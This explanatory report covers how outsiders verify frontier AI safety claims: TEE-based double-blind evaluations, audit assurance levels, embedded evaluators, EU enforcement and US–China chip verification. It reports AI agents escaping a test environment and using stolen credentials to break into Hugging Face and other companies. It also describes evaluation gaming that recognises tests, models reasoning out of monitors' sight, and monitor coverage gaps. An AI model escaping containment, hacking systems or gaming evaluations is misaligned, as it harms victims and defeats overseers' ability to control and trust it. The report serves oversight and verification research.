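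A developer could instead give the evaluator the weights to test on its own machines. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) explains that developers resist this because the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and a thief could sell or misuse the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

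Bucknall and colleagues define a privacy problem as an overlap between the information one party wants to keep private and the information the other party needs. The problem is mutual if this happens in both directions. Evaluators want to keep their questions private because a leak would spoil the test and because questions about weapons or hacking may themselves contain dangerous information. The risk of leaks helps explain why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, and not on its fully secret ones.

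### The 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops open-source privacy software, first tried to solve this problem in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test that used only public material. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, for the institute's confidential data.

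Each side first published a mock version of its asset, with the right format but invented contents, so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real assets. Both sides reviewed and approved the code. The model and the questions then went over encrypted connections to a TEE running on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The TEE ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

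With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the assets, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, so the participants spent most of the time agreeing on what to run. Five questions are too few to learn anything useful about a model, but the exercise showed that a company and a government body could complete the procedure together.

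The GPT-2 test also avoided the problem that a developer with a commercial model would want to hide some of its code as well as its weights. The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, and Anthropic could see the institute's evaluation code, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

### Letting two parties share one TEE

A TEE protects its user from the cloud company that owns the machine, but a double-blind test has two users who also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues explain the solution with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short open-source program that accepts two balances, names the richer person, deletes everything and shuts down. One of them starts the program in a TEE. Both check the signed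 measurement to confirm that the TEE is running the agreed program before sending their balances.

The millionaires can read every line of the program, but a developer's code for running its model and an evaluator's test code may each contain trade secrets. If either side hides part of its code, that part could copy the other side's secrets and send them out.

The proposed solution is to restrict what the hidden code can do. Programs for running AI models consist largely of basic operations from public libraries such as PyTorch. An operation like adding two arrays of numbers can't send data anywhere, unlike opening a network connection. The two sides therefore agree on a list of harmless operations, and an OpenMined tool called syft-restrict confirms that the hidden passages use nothing else. The evaluator can then approve code it can't read, knowing that the code can't send out the evaluator's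 questions.

### The Gemini test, step by step

The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had described as the fastest and cheapest model in its 2.5 family. The model had been generally available for more than a year, so a leak of its weights would have harmed Google much less than a leak of the weights of its newest model.

Two evaluators tested the model separately. AVERI, the nonprofit behind *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for independent audits, used questions from MLCommons' safety benchmark, AILuminate. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions, designed to elicit content that would be harmful specifically in Singapore.

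OpenMined's PySyft software managed the uploads and approvals. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers its questions and test code.
2. One party starts and pays for the TEE. This party can switch the TEE off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party asks the TEE for a signed measurement of its software.
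4. If their programs need to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions of the model or the questions.
5. Each party uploads its code and its secret asset, hiding parts of the code if necessary.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it. The TEE runs nothing until both have approved.
7. The TEE runs the test and sends the results to whichever party, or parties, they chose in advance.

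The TEE was a virtual machine on Google Cloud, protected by Intel TDX, with one Nvidia H100 GPU. Intel's chip held the key that signs measurements and a temporary key that encrypts the TEE's memory. The chip destroys the temporary key when the TEE stops. The proposed design also puts a connection key in the signed report, the usual protection against a machine passing off another machine's attestation as its own.

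AVERI encrypted its questions before they entered the TEE. The model's answers also came out of the TEE, in encrypted form, although a diagram of the general method shows only overall scores coming out. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Google then received a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers in either evaluation.

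Nobody has published a score for the model, and the technical report doesn't give the number of questions. The score may be missing because MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid publishing unofficial results from any part of the benchmark, though that wouldn't explain the missing result from Singapore's own questions. The public can therefore learn about a testing method from the pilot, but nothing about how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is.

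### Difficulties in practice

Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing. They put the TEE's overhead at under 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia's work on the H100, not from measurements in the pilot.

The pilot also departed from their own design in ways that matter to anyone who distrusts Google:

| | The design | The pilot |
|---|---|---|
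| Checking the attestation | Each party checks the chip maker's signature itself | Google's services signed and verified the attestation report |
| Connecting measurements to source code | Anyone can rebuild the software and get the same measurement | The operating system's source was open, but outsiders couldn't reproduce the individual builds |
| Restricting the developer's hidden code | Hidden code uses only operations on the agreed list | Some of Google's code was neither open to inspection nor restricted to the list |

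The builds weren't reproducible because they include Google's private signing keys. An outside party had validated the build process, which gives some reassurance, but less than the design offers with reproducible builds. In that case, one honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and getting a different measurement.

The code was not restricted to open-source components because rewriting the software for Gemini that way would have been too much engineering work for the project. AVERI knew about this and accepted the arrangement.

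Larger models will be harder to test this way. The pilot's model fitted on one GPU, but the biggest models need many machines. NVIDIA supports confidential computing across up to eight of its newer Blackwell GPUs, with encrypted links between them. To use more than eight, engineers would have to connect several protected machines. In 2024, Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a large cluster could reveal proprietary details of a model.

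### What the test proves to someone who distrusts Google

A TEE is usually trusted because the cloud company would have to collude with the chip maker to defeat it. This is reassuring when the cloud company has little interest in the outcome, but in the pilot Google owned the model, supplied the cloud and verified the attestation. Although Intel and Nvidia made the chips, the evaluators relied on Google's services to learn what Intel's chip had reported.

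The questions were nevertheless well protected from accidents. They never sat in readable form on an ordinary Google server, so nobody could accidentally copy them from a log into training data. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) emphasises this problem most, and the pilot's solution is clearly better than a contract. It also protects the questions from a curious employee who can administer the servers but has no influence over the attestation service.

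Protection from Google as a whole is much weaker. Google's attestation service could have approved a machine running altered software, and the evaluators would have sent their questions to it. Google's uninspected code could also have copied the questions out of a genuine TEE. The program serving Gemini exchanged data through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine, so it didn't need a network connection, but this wouldn't stop it from opening one. The evaluators would need evidence that the TEE blocked every other route out.

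There is no sign that Google did any of this, and it would have risked a great deal by stealing questions for an old, cheap model. The incentive to cheat could be much greater where Isaac and colleagues think double-blind testing will matter most, such as in cybersecurity tests and evaluations by governments. A state that suspects a company of hiding its newest model's hacking abilities shouldn't rely on that company's attestation service.

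If the attestation was accurate, the answers came from the model and software in the TEE, and Google couldn't replace them with better ones afterwards. Keeping the questions secret also prevented Google from training the model on them. But the uninspected code could still have distorted the score by recognising the test and making the model more cautious, much as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests. It wouldn't have needed the questions in advance, because it could have identified the test from running in the evaluation TEE.

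The grading took place outside the TEE, so anyone who relies on the result has to trust AVERI. AVERI took no payment and refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. However, MINT Research reports that AVERI accepts free use of models from several of these companies, including Google DeepMind. Half of the technical report's thirty authors list Google as an affiliation, and OpenMined names Google among its early funders. The available accounts of the pilot therefore come mostly from people who took part in it.

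A measurement taken when a TEE starts up misses later changes in memory. Trask and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they speculate that if a future advanced model tampered with its weights or its test environment, the measurement would no longer match and the TEE would halt at once. They themselves warn, when explaining TEEs, that an administrator with remote access could change the code after the TEE had issued its signed measurement. Detecting a model's tampering as it happens would require continuous measurement by software that the model can't reach.

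Even an honest score is limited evidence of how a model will behave. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much outside the settings of the test.

The pilot did not establish that the model in the TEE was the one Google serves to the public. Google supplied the weights, and no evidence connects them to its public service. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer may have a commercial reason to test one version and deploy another, since a safer model may be less useful to customers. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. Evaluators would still need a way to check that the identifier was attached to the right weights.

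A copy of the model in a TEE allows a partial check of whether the public service runs the same model, because it provides the comparison copy that statistical tests of closed models usually lack. In a future evaluation, AVERI could send a few hundred ordinary, non-secret questions to both the TEE copy and the public service, then apply a test like Gao and colleagues'. Such tests can mistake added instructions for a different model and miss occasional substitution.

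### Connecting the audit to the model that users reach

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that, like the Gemini pilot, uses a TEE to keep the model secret from the auditor and the questions secret from the developer. The system also lets a user check that an answer came from a model that had been through a particular audit.

In the audit, the developer loads the encrypted model, M, and the auditor loads its encrypted code, C, and questions, D. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements, and produces a single overall result, R. The chip then signs a statement containing

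H(M), H(C), H(D), R

The statement goes into a public log, where it ties the result to exactly those files without revealing them.

To offer the model to the public, the developer loads M into another TEE. This TEE fetches the audit statement from the log, hashes the loaded model, and stops if the hash differs from H(M). Each answer to a user's prompt comes with a second signed statement that links the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. If a supposedly safe model gives a dangerous answer, the user can show this statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. The system would also catch honest mistakes, such as a developer deploying last month's version.

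Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in an AWS Nitro Enclave, and tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Nitro Enclaves couldn't use a GPU and had limited memory, so the researchers quantised the model to 4 bits per weight. They compared the enclave version with the same quantised model on an ordinary server and with a 16-bit version on a GPU.

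| | Enclave | Ordinary server | GPU server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave hardly changed the scores, and the small differences between the first two columns probably come from randomness in the answers. The main problem is speed, since a 100-token answer takes almost a minute at 1.84 tokens per second. The paper's headline figure is that the system costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that ratio matches the ordinary server, not the enclave. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from doing without a GPU, and Cai and colleagues' measurements on a protected H100 suggest that newer hardware would remove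 nearly all of it.

If the full model is too large for the audit TEE, the system lets the developer have a quantised copy audited and then deploy the original. A TEE makes the copy and signs a statement that it came from the original, so the developer cannot submit an unrelated model. But the audit result applies only to the copy. In the prototype, the two versions' MMLU scores differed by more than seven percentage points, so users should want an audit of the exact version they are using.

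Google would have to serve Gemini to the public from TEEs that return this kind of evidence, and users' software would have to check it. The evidence would cover only those servers, so, as with Proof-of-Guardrail, a user who accepted answers without valid evidence would have no protection from an unaudited model running elsewhere.

### Finding a verifier other than Google

Google's role in checking the attestation is probably the easiest weakness to fix. Evaluators could check the chip's signed report themselves, as the design by Trask and colleagues requires. Those without the expertise could delegate the check to someone independent of Google.

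In June 2026 DigiCert, best known for issuing the certificates that identify websites, announced a commercial service that would independently attest to systems running on Google Cloud. Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* describes the service as giving customers signed evidence that their software and the machine it runs on are genuine and unmodified. An evaluator could then refuse to send its questions until both Google and DigiCert had approved the same machine.

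This would partly answer the doubts about the pilot. DigiCert developed the service with Google over a year, and it complements Google's attestation. Its value to a sceptic depends on whether DigiCert examines the evidence signed by the chip or relies on what Google's systems pass on. A second verifier also can't make up for code that nobody has inspected.

Using another company's cloud would separate the roles further. The 2024 rehearsal was stronger than the Gemini pilot in this respect, because Anthropic supplied the model, Microsoft supplied the cloud, and Microsoft and Nvidia supplied the attestation services. Google could run a future test on a competitor's servers, but it would then have to trust a TEE to protect its weights from the competitor, just as the pilot's evaluators had to trust one to protect their questions from Google.

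Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several kinds of TEE, so that people can choose which maker's attestation to believe. This makes the result harder to fake, but a flaw in any one of the TEEs could expose both the model and the questions. An evaluator that mainly wants to keep its questions secret would do better to have several independent verifiers check a single machine.

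## Frontier developers' safety claims: what auditors and the EU accept as evidence

Google's double-blind pilot tested one model on one protected machine, but a leading developer's safety claims usually cover the whole company. When OpenAI or Anthropic says that its models are contained, monitored and tested, the claim includes models that only its staff use, and whether it is true depends on what managers do when a test goes badly. In 2026, outsiders learned about these things mostly from the companies and from evaluators the companies had invited.

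### What outsiders could learn in 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Days later, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Break-ins like these can leave traces on the victims' servers, but if an agent had escaped without accessing anyone else's systems, only the developer would have had a record of it.

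OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents had gaps that outsiders had no way of knowing about. From 21 July to 11 August, OpenAI let in one researcher each from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. The two could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they worked under escort on devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several weaknesses in the monitoring system and estimated that it was set up to cover only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, as CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reported.

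OpenAI later said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

Outsiders have somewhat better evidence about testing. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it access through an API, which lets programs query a model. METR could test the final model and a "railfree" version, read the model's raw reasoning, and consult OpenAI's written answers to a questionnaire. It ran its own tests, so it did not have to accept OpenAI's scores. But it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post, so readers can't tell whether that approval changed anything.

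A short statement about redactions can reduce this problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers then rely on METR's judgement of what was important rather than the companies'.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale for how much an audit proves. An audit's level depends on what the auditor can examine and what the auditor still has to assume.

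| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on or off, plus some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company states is true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, staff in several departments | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
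| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Every model in full, continuous monitoring, any process or decision the auditor chooses | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure and short-notice inspections | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography |

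An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That is useful, but the auditor would not detect an undisclosed model or deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and uses statistical signatures, much like the tests for hosted models, to check that the audited model is the one in use. This should catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but is unlikely to catch a sophisticated deception.

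Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best existing practice when they wrote, and only some very recent assessments had reached it. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol five months later still closely fits the description of AAL-1. Reaching AAL-2 requires more standardised methods and agreed ways to protect trade secrets, which Brundage and colleagues thought the industry could have by mid-2026 if it invested in them.

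They want auditors to look at the whole company because a correct finding about one system can give a false impression of the rest, which they call an abstraction error. A developer may run dozens of versions of its models, some with weaker filters or wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could examine the public chatbot, find it well controlled, and miss an internal agent with access to the company's servers. The break-ins in the summer of 2026 came from testing, which an audit of a public product would not have covered.

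The upper two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not yet feasible, mainly because the auditor has to establish that nothing important is missing. An employee could disable a safety feature with a small change or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. One partial remedy is compute accounting, which compares the computing power a company has with the work it reports. Any hidden training run can then be no larger than the unexplained remainder, but accurate accounting is technically difficult. Auditors would also have to keep checking, since a conclusion can go out of date within days, and the access they need could expose the secrets a company most wants to protect. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if significant investment began soon.

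### The role of hardware evidence

Hardware attestation appears on the scale only at AAL-4. There it would help auditors conclude, for example, that a company had kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning models for dangerous capabilities, even if the company had tried to evade the checks. Auditors would also take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering. At AAL-3, the company's logs and compute accounts would carry cryptographic evidence of their origin, but a compromised hardware supply chain could still defeat the audit.

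Brundage and colleagues describe a different use for TEEs, in double-blind tests like the 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2. They list other hardware as research, including devices that would track some properties of a computation without revealing the rest. Another idea is the data diode, a link that lets data travel in only one direction. It could send out a small, agreed amount of information showing that a data centre was still running an audited model and hadn't switched to training a new one, without letting anyone send commands in.

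Even at AAL-4, auditors would interview staff, inspect buildings without warning and offer bounties to whistleblowers. Attestation covers only the machines that auditors know about, but a bounty might persuade an employee to reveal one the company never declared.

Placing attestation at the top makes sense if its purpose is to catch an operator determined to cheat, but it could also serve a smaller purpose much sooner. If METR had reviewed OpenAI's repaired monitoring software, for example, signed measurements could have shown each week that the production machines still ran the reviewed version. A return visit might work nearly as well, and the visitors could also check how much agent traffic still bypassed the monitor, which measuring the monitor would not reveal.

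### Evaluators with staff-like access

Developers began moving beyond short tests in late 2026. Brundage and colleagues had suggested embedded auditors, with roughly an employee's access, as a low-tech way to monitor a company continuously. American regulators use this approach at nuclear power plants and the largest financial institutions.

Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, CNA reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the internal design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can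 question publicly without revealing the withheld information. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs permission to publish.

In November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four a credible choice but argues that the pilots fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

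These arrangements give evaluators much more access than AAL-1, and METR's role at Anthropic has some features of the higher levels. But at AAL-3, an auditor could examine any area of concern, and someone other than the company would pay. Here the companies choose their evaluators and decide what stays off limits. Excluding model architecture could be a serious gap, because some new designs may let a model reason without writing down its steps, which would make it harder to monitor.

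At a minimum, an outsider needs to know what the evaluators couldn't examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain this publicly "meta-transparency" and treats OpenAI's agreement to it as essential. A finding of no serious problems is much stronger evidence if readers know whether the evaluators saw all the internal agents or only the ones OpenAI selected.

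### Logs and inspections under the EU AI Act

A regulator can seek evidence without the operator's invitation. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of automatic logging throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 puts a similar duty on organisations that use the system. The operator therefore keeps the evidence about itself, and none of these articles requires it to send anyone else a copy as events occur.

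The EU postponed these duties in a July 2026 amendment. According to Zhao and colleagues, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. They cover high-risk systems, not general-purpose models as such. An experimental agent in a developer's own test environment would probably fall outside them.

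Separate rules require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and AI acting outside human control (Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. Evaluators can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including the source code.

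The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a risk or take a model off the market, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a provider for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request, so the provider has a reason to answer carefully even when nobody can check every answer.

As the Act stands, none of these provisions requires hardware attestation. The logging articles require records to exist but don't specify how an outsider could confirm that they are genuine, let alone complete. A provider could offer signed measurements as part of its evidence, and the Commission might find them useful for checking that the model in service is the one that was evaluated.

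### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first big test of these powers involved Anthropic and OpenAI. Both told it about the summer's incidents before making them public, an official said on 31 July. In October the Commission sent both companies formal requests for information about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. It had first taken advice from a panel of scientific experts.

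By early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings that month or in January, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said on the record only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

One of the Commission's questions was whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU. The developers can best answer this because they have their agents' logs. OpenAI spent months reviewing its agents' activity and notifying the organisations affected. The Commission can compare the answers with records from Hugging Face and other known victims, which provide a reasonably good independent check. It would have no such records for a victim that OpenAI has not identified and that has not noticed the intrusion.

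Testing the model would not fill this gap. Evaluators working through an API might show that a model can break out of a badly secured environment, but they couldn't reconstruct how OpenAI had secured its environment in July. The Commission needs configuration files, access records and the people who worked there to do that.

The Act's reach is also in dispute, and some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the official's reading prevails, the Commission can investigate after a model escapes, but until then the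 public has little besides the developer's word that the containment works.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Audits at every AAL include staff interviews, which work only if employees can speak without fearing for their jobs. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for a "breach of trust". Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

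OpenAI says the three researchers it dismissed broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denies punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. OpenAI was investigating a leak about the design of its Astra model and suspected the three of passing secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist. Security staff examined their phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

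The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says he heard that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. Wang says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

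The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not published details of the violations, and METR declined to comment. An employer can have legitimate reasons to keep a personnel investigation private, and it has to stop real leaks. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to auditors, because those employees can't tell what was allowed. In a post on X, Wang worried that staff will be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Korbak says former colleagues have expressed that fear, which is second-hand evidence from one side of the dispute.

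Clear rules would help whichever account is true. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the three researchers' letter asked OpenAI to state how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Anthropic has told its staff that they should share information with METR, except for listed categories such as model architecture. METR wants developers to go further and allow private interviews, so that managers don't learn who said what.

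### Whether penalties can replace technical proof

There is a good case that a regulator with strong legal powers doesn't need hardware proof from a developer. It can demand records, compare them with what staff and victims say, and punish false answers. A large deception needs many people to keep quiet, and more than a thousand AI company employees were willing to sign a public letter in July calling for slower development. Two researchers given access to OpenAI also found serious gaps in its monitoring in three weeks without any signed measurements. Attesting the monitoring software before their visit would have given outsiders strong evidence that OpenAI was running it, but wouldn't have revealed the gaps.

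Fines deter deception only if the company expects someone to find out. The maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, equals about 11 days' revenue. A company that saw a one-in-ten chance of getting caught would face an expected fine of about one day's revenue, and concealing a problem that would delay an important product could easily be worth more. Losing access to the EU market is a much greater threat, but the company would also weigh it by the chance of getting caught. Volkswagen deceived regulators for years despite laws under which it eventually paid billions. Independent records and attestation would make legal penalties more effective by raising the chance of detection.

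Penalties also do little about problems a company doesn't know it has. OpenAI could have sincerely believed that it was monitoring its agents properly. A fine for misleading the Commission would not have revealed the missing traffic, but a second record of all agent activity, or an outsider with access to the code, could have.

Measuring devices can't verify other claims, such as a developer's promise to delay a release if the tests look bad, or its claim that its safety team can overrule its product managers. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general alleged an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court would weigh that allegation using emails, testimony and the company's past decisions. Hardware could contribute a few facts, such as a signed and dated measurement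 showing that a model was in service before the date on its safety approval. But an auditor would have to ask the people who gave that approval whether they felt free to refuse it.

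## A US–China agreement on AI computing: verification when neither side trusts the other's chips

The United States and China cannot demand documents from each other or fine each other for false answers, as the European Commission can with OpenAI. Neither country could rely on the other's courts or auditors to expose cheating.

No treaty yet limits how either country uses AI chips. CBS News reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel. It would let each side alert the other to serious incidents, and American officials also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, Rediff reported in *Humans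 Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work.

None of these promises lets either side look inside the other's data centres. A limit on which models each country may train or run would probably require such access, because a state that obeyed the limit while its rival cheated could fall behind. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could allow more cooperation by giving each country more confidence in the other's commitments. Researchers have started designing such checks, but no government has agreed to accept them.

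### Why each side may reject the other's root of trust

Suppose the US and China agreed that their data centres would run only models on an approved list. The obvious way to check would be remote attestation, in which every AI chip signs a measurement of the software it runs. For this to work, both countries would have to trust the hardware root of trust that produces the signature.

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the American chip maker Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip it sold to Chinese customers. The regulator said Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025).

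A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exported advanced chips to report their location. A House committee approved it in 2026, and senators included a version in their annual defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) explains that the bill's supporters hope to catch smugglers. A Chinese official could reasonably see the same location reporting as foreign monitoring.

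The delivery route gives China another reason to distrust Nvidia's chips, because someone could tamper with them in the United States. Nvidia may now sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese companies, but the chips have to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the US government can collect a tariff, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026).

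Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that whoever controls the signing keys can fake a chip's report. China would therefore have to believe that Nvidia, Intel and AMD had never certified a false key for the US government, and the United States would have to believe the same of any Chinese chip maker and its government.

| Data centre | Why the inspecting state may reject the evidence | Why the host state may distrust the chips |
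|---|---|---|
| American, with American chips | The US government could pressure the maker to certify false keys | Little reason |
| Chinese, with American chips | Chinese engineers have physical access to the chips | They might contain tracking or shutdown functions |
| Chinese, with Chinese chips | The Chinese government could pressure the maker, and Chinese engineers have physical access | Little reason |

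Neither side could prove its chips trustworthy just by letting the other examine them. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites researchers who hid a malicious change in a chip without adding any circuitry or altering its layout. Even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it. Nuclear arms-control researchers have also spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and by Cankaya's account they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

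### Physical possession of the chips

A state that owns a data centre can take its servers apart in private. Research published in 2025 showed that an owner with physical access can defeat attestation on current server chips.

Chip makers don't promise to prevent this. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware, TEEs generally aren't meant to stop sophisticated physical attacks. Ansari cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that the security features of Nvidia's H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Nvidia designed those features for clouds that many customers share. A cloud company has little to gain from attacking its own servers, and locked cages and cameras help deter rogue employees. Under a treaty, the party suspected of cheating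 would own the building, the cages and the cameras, so they wouldn't deter it.

The proposed remedies therefore protect the area around the chip. Cankaya, for example, proposes that both sides monitor who enters a data centre and which devices they touch, using cameras, sensors and perhaps vetted guards of diverse backgrounds. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) points out in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that the cameras need protection too, because a sophisticated attacker could interfere with them.

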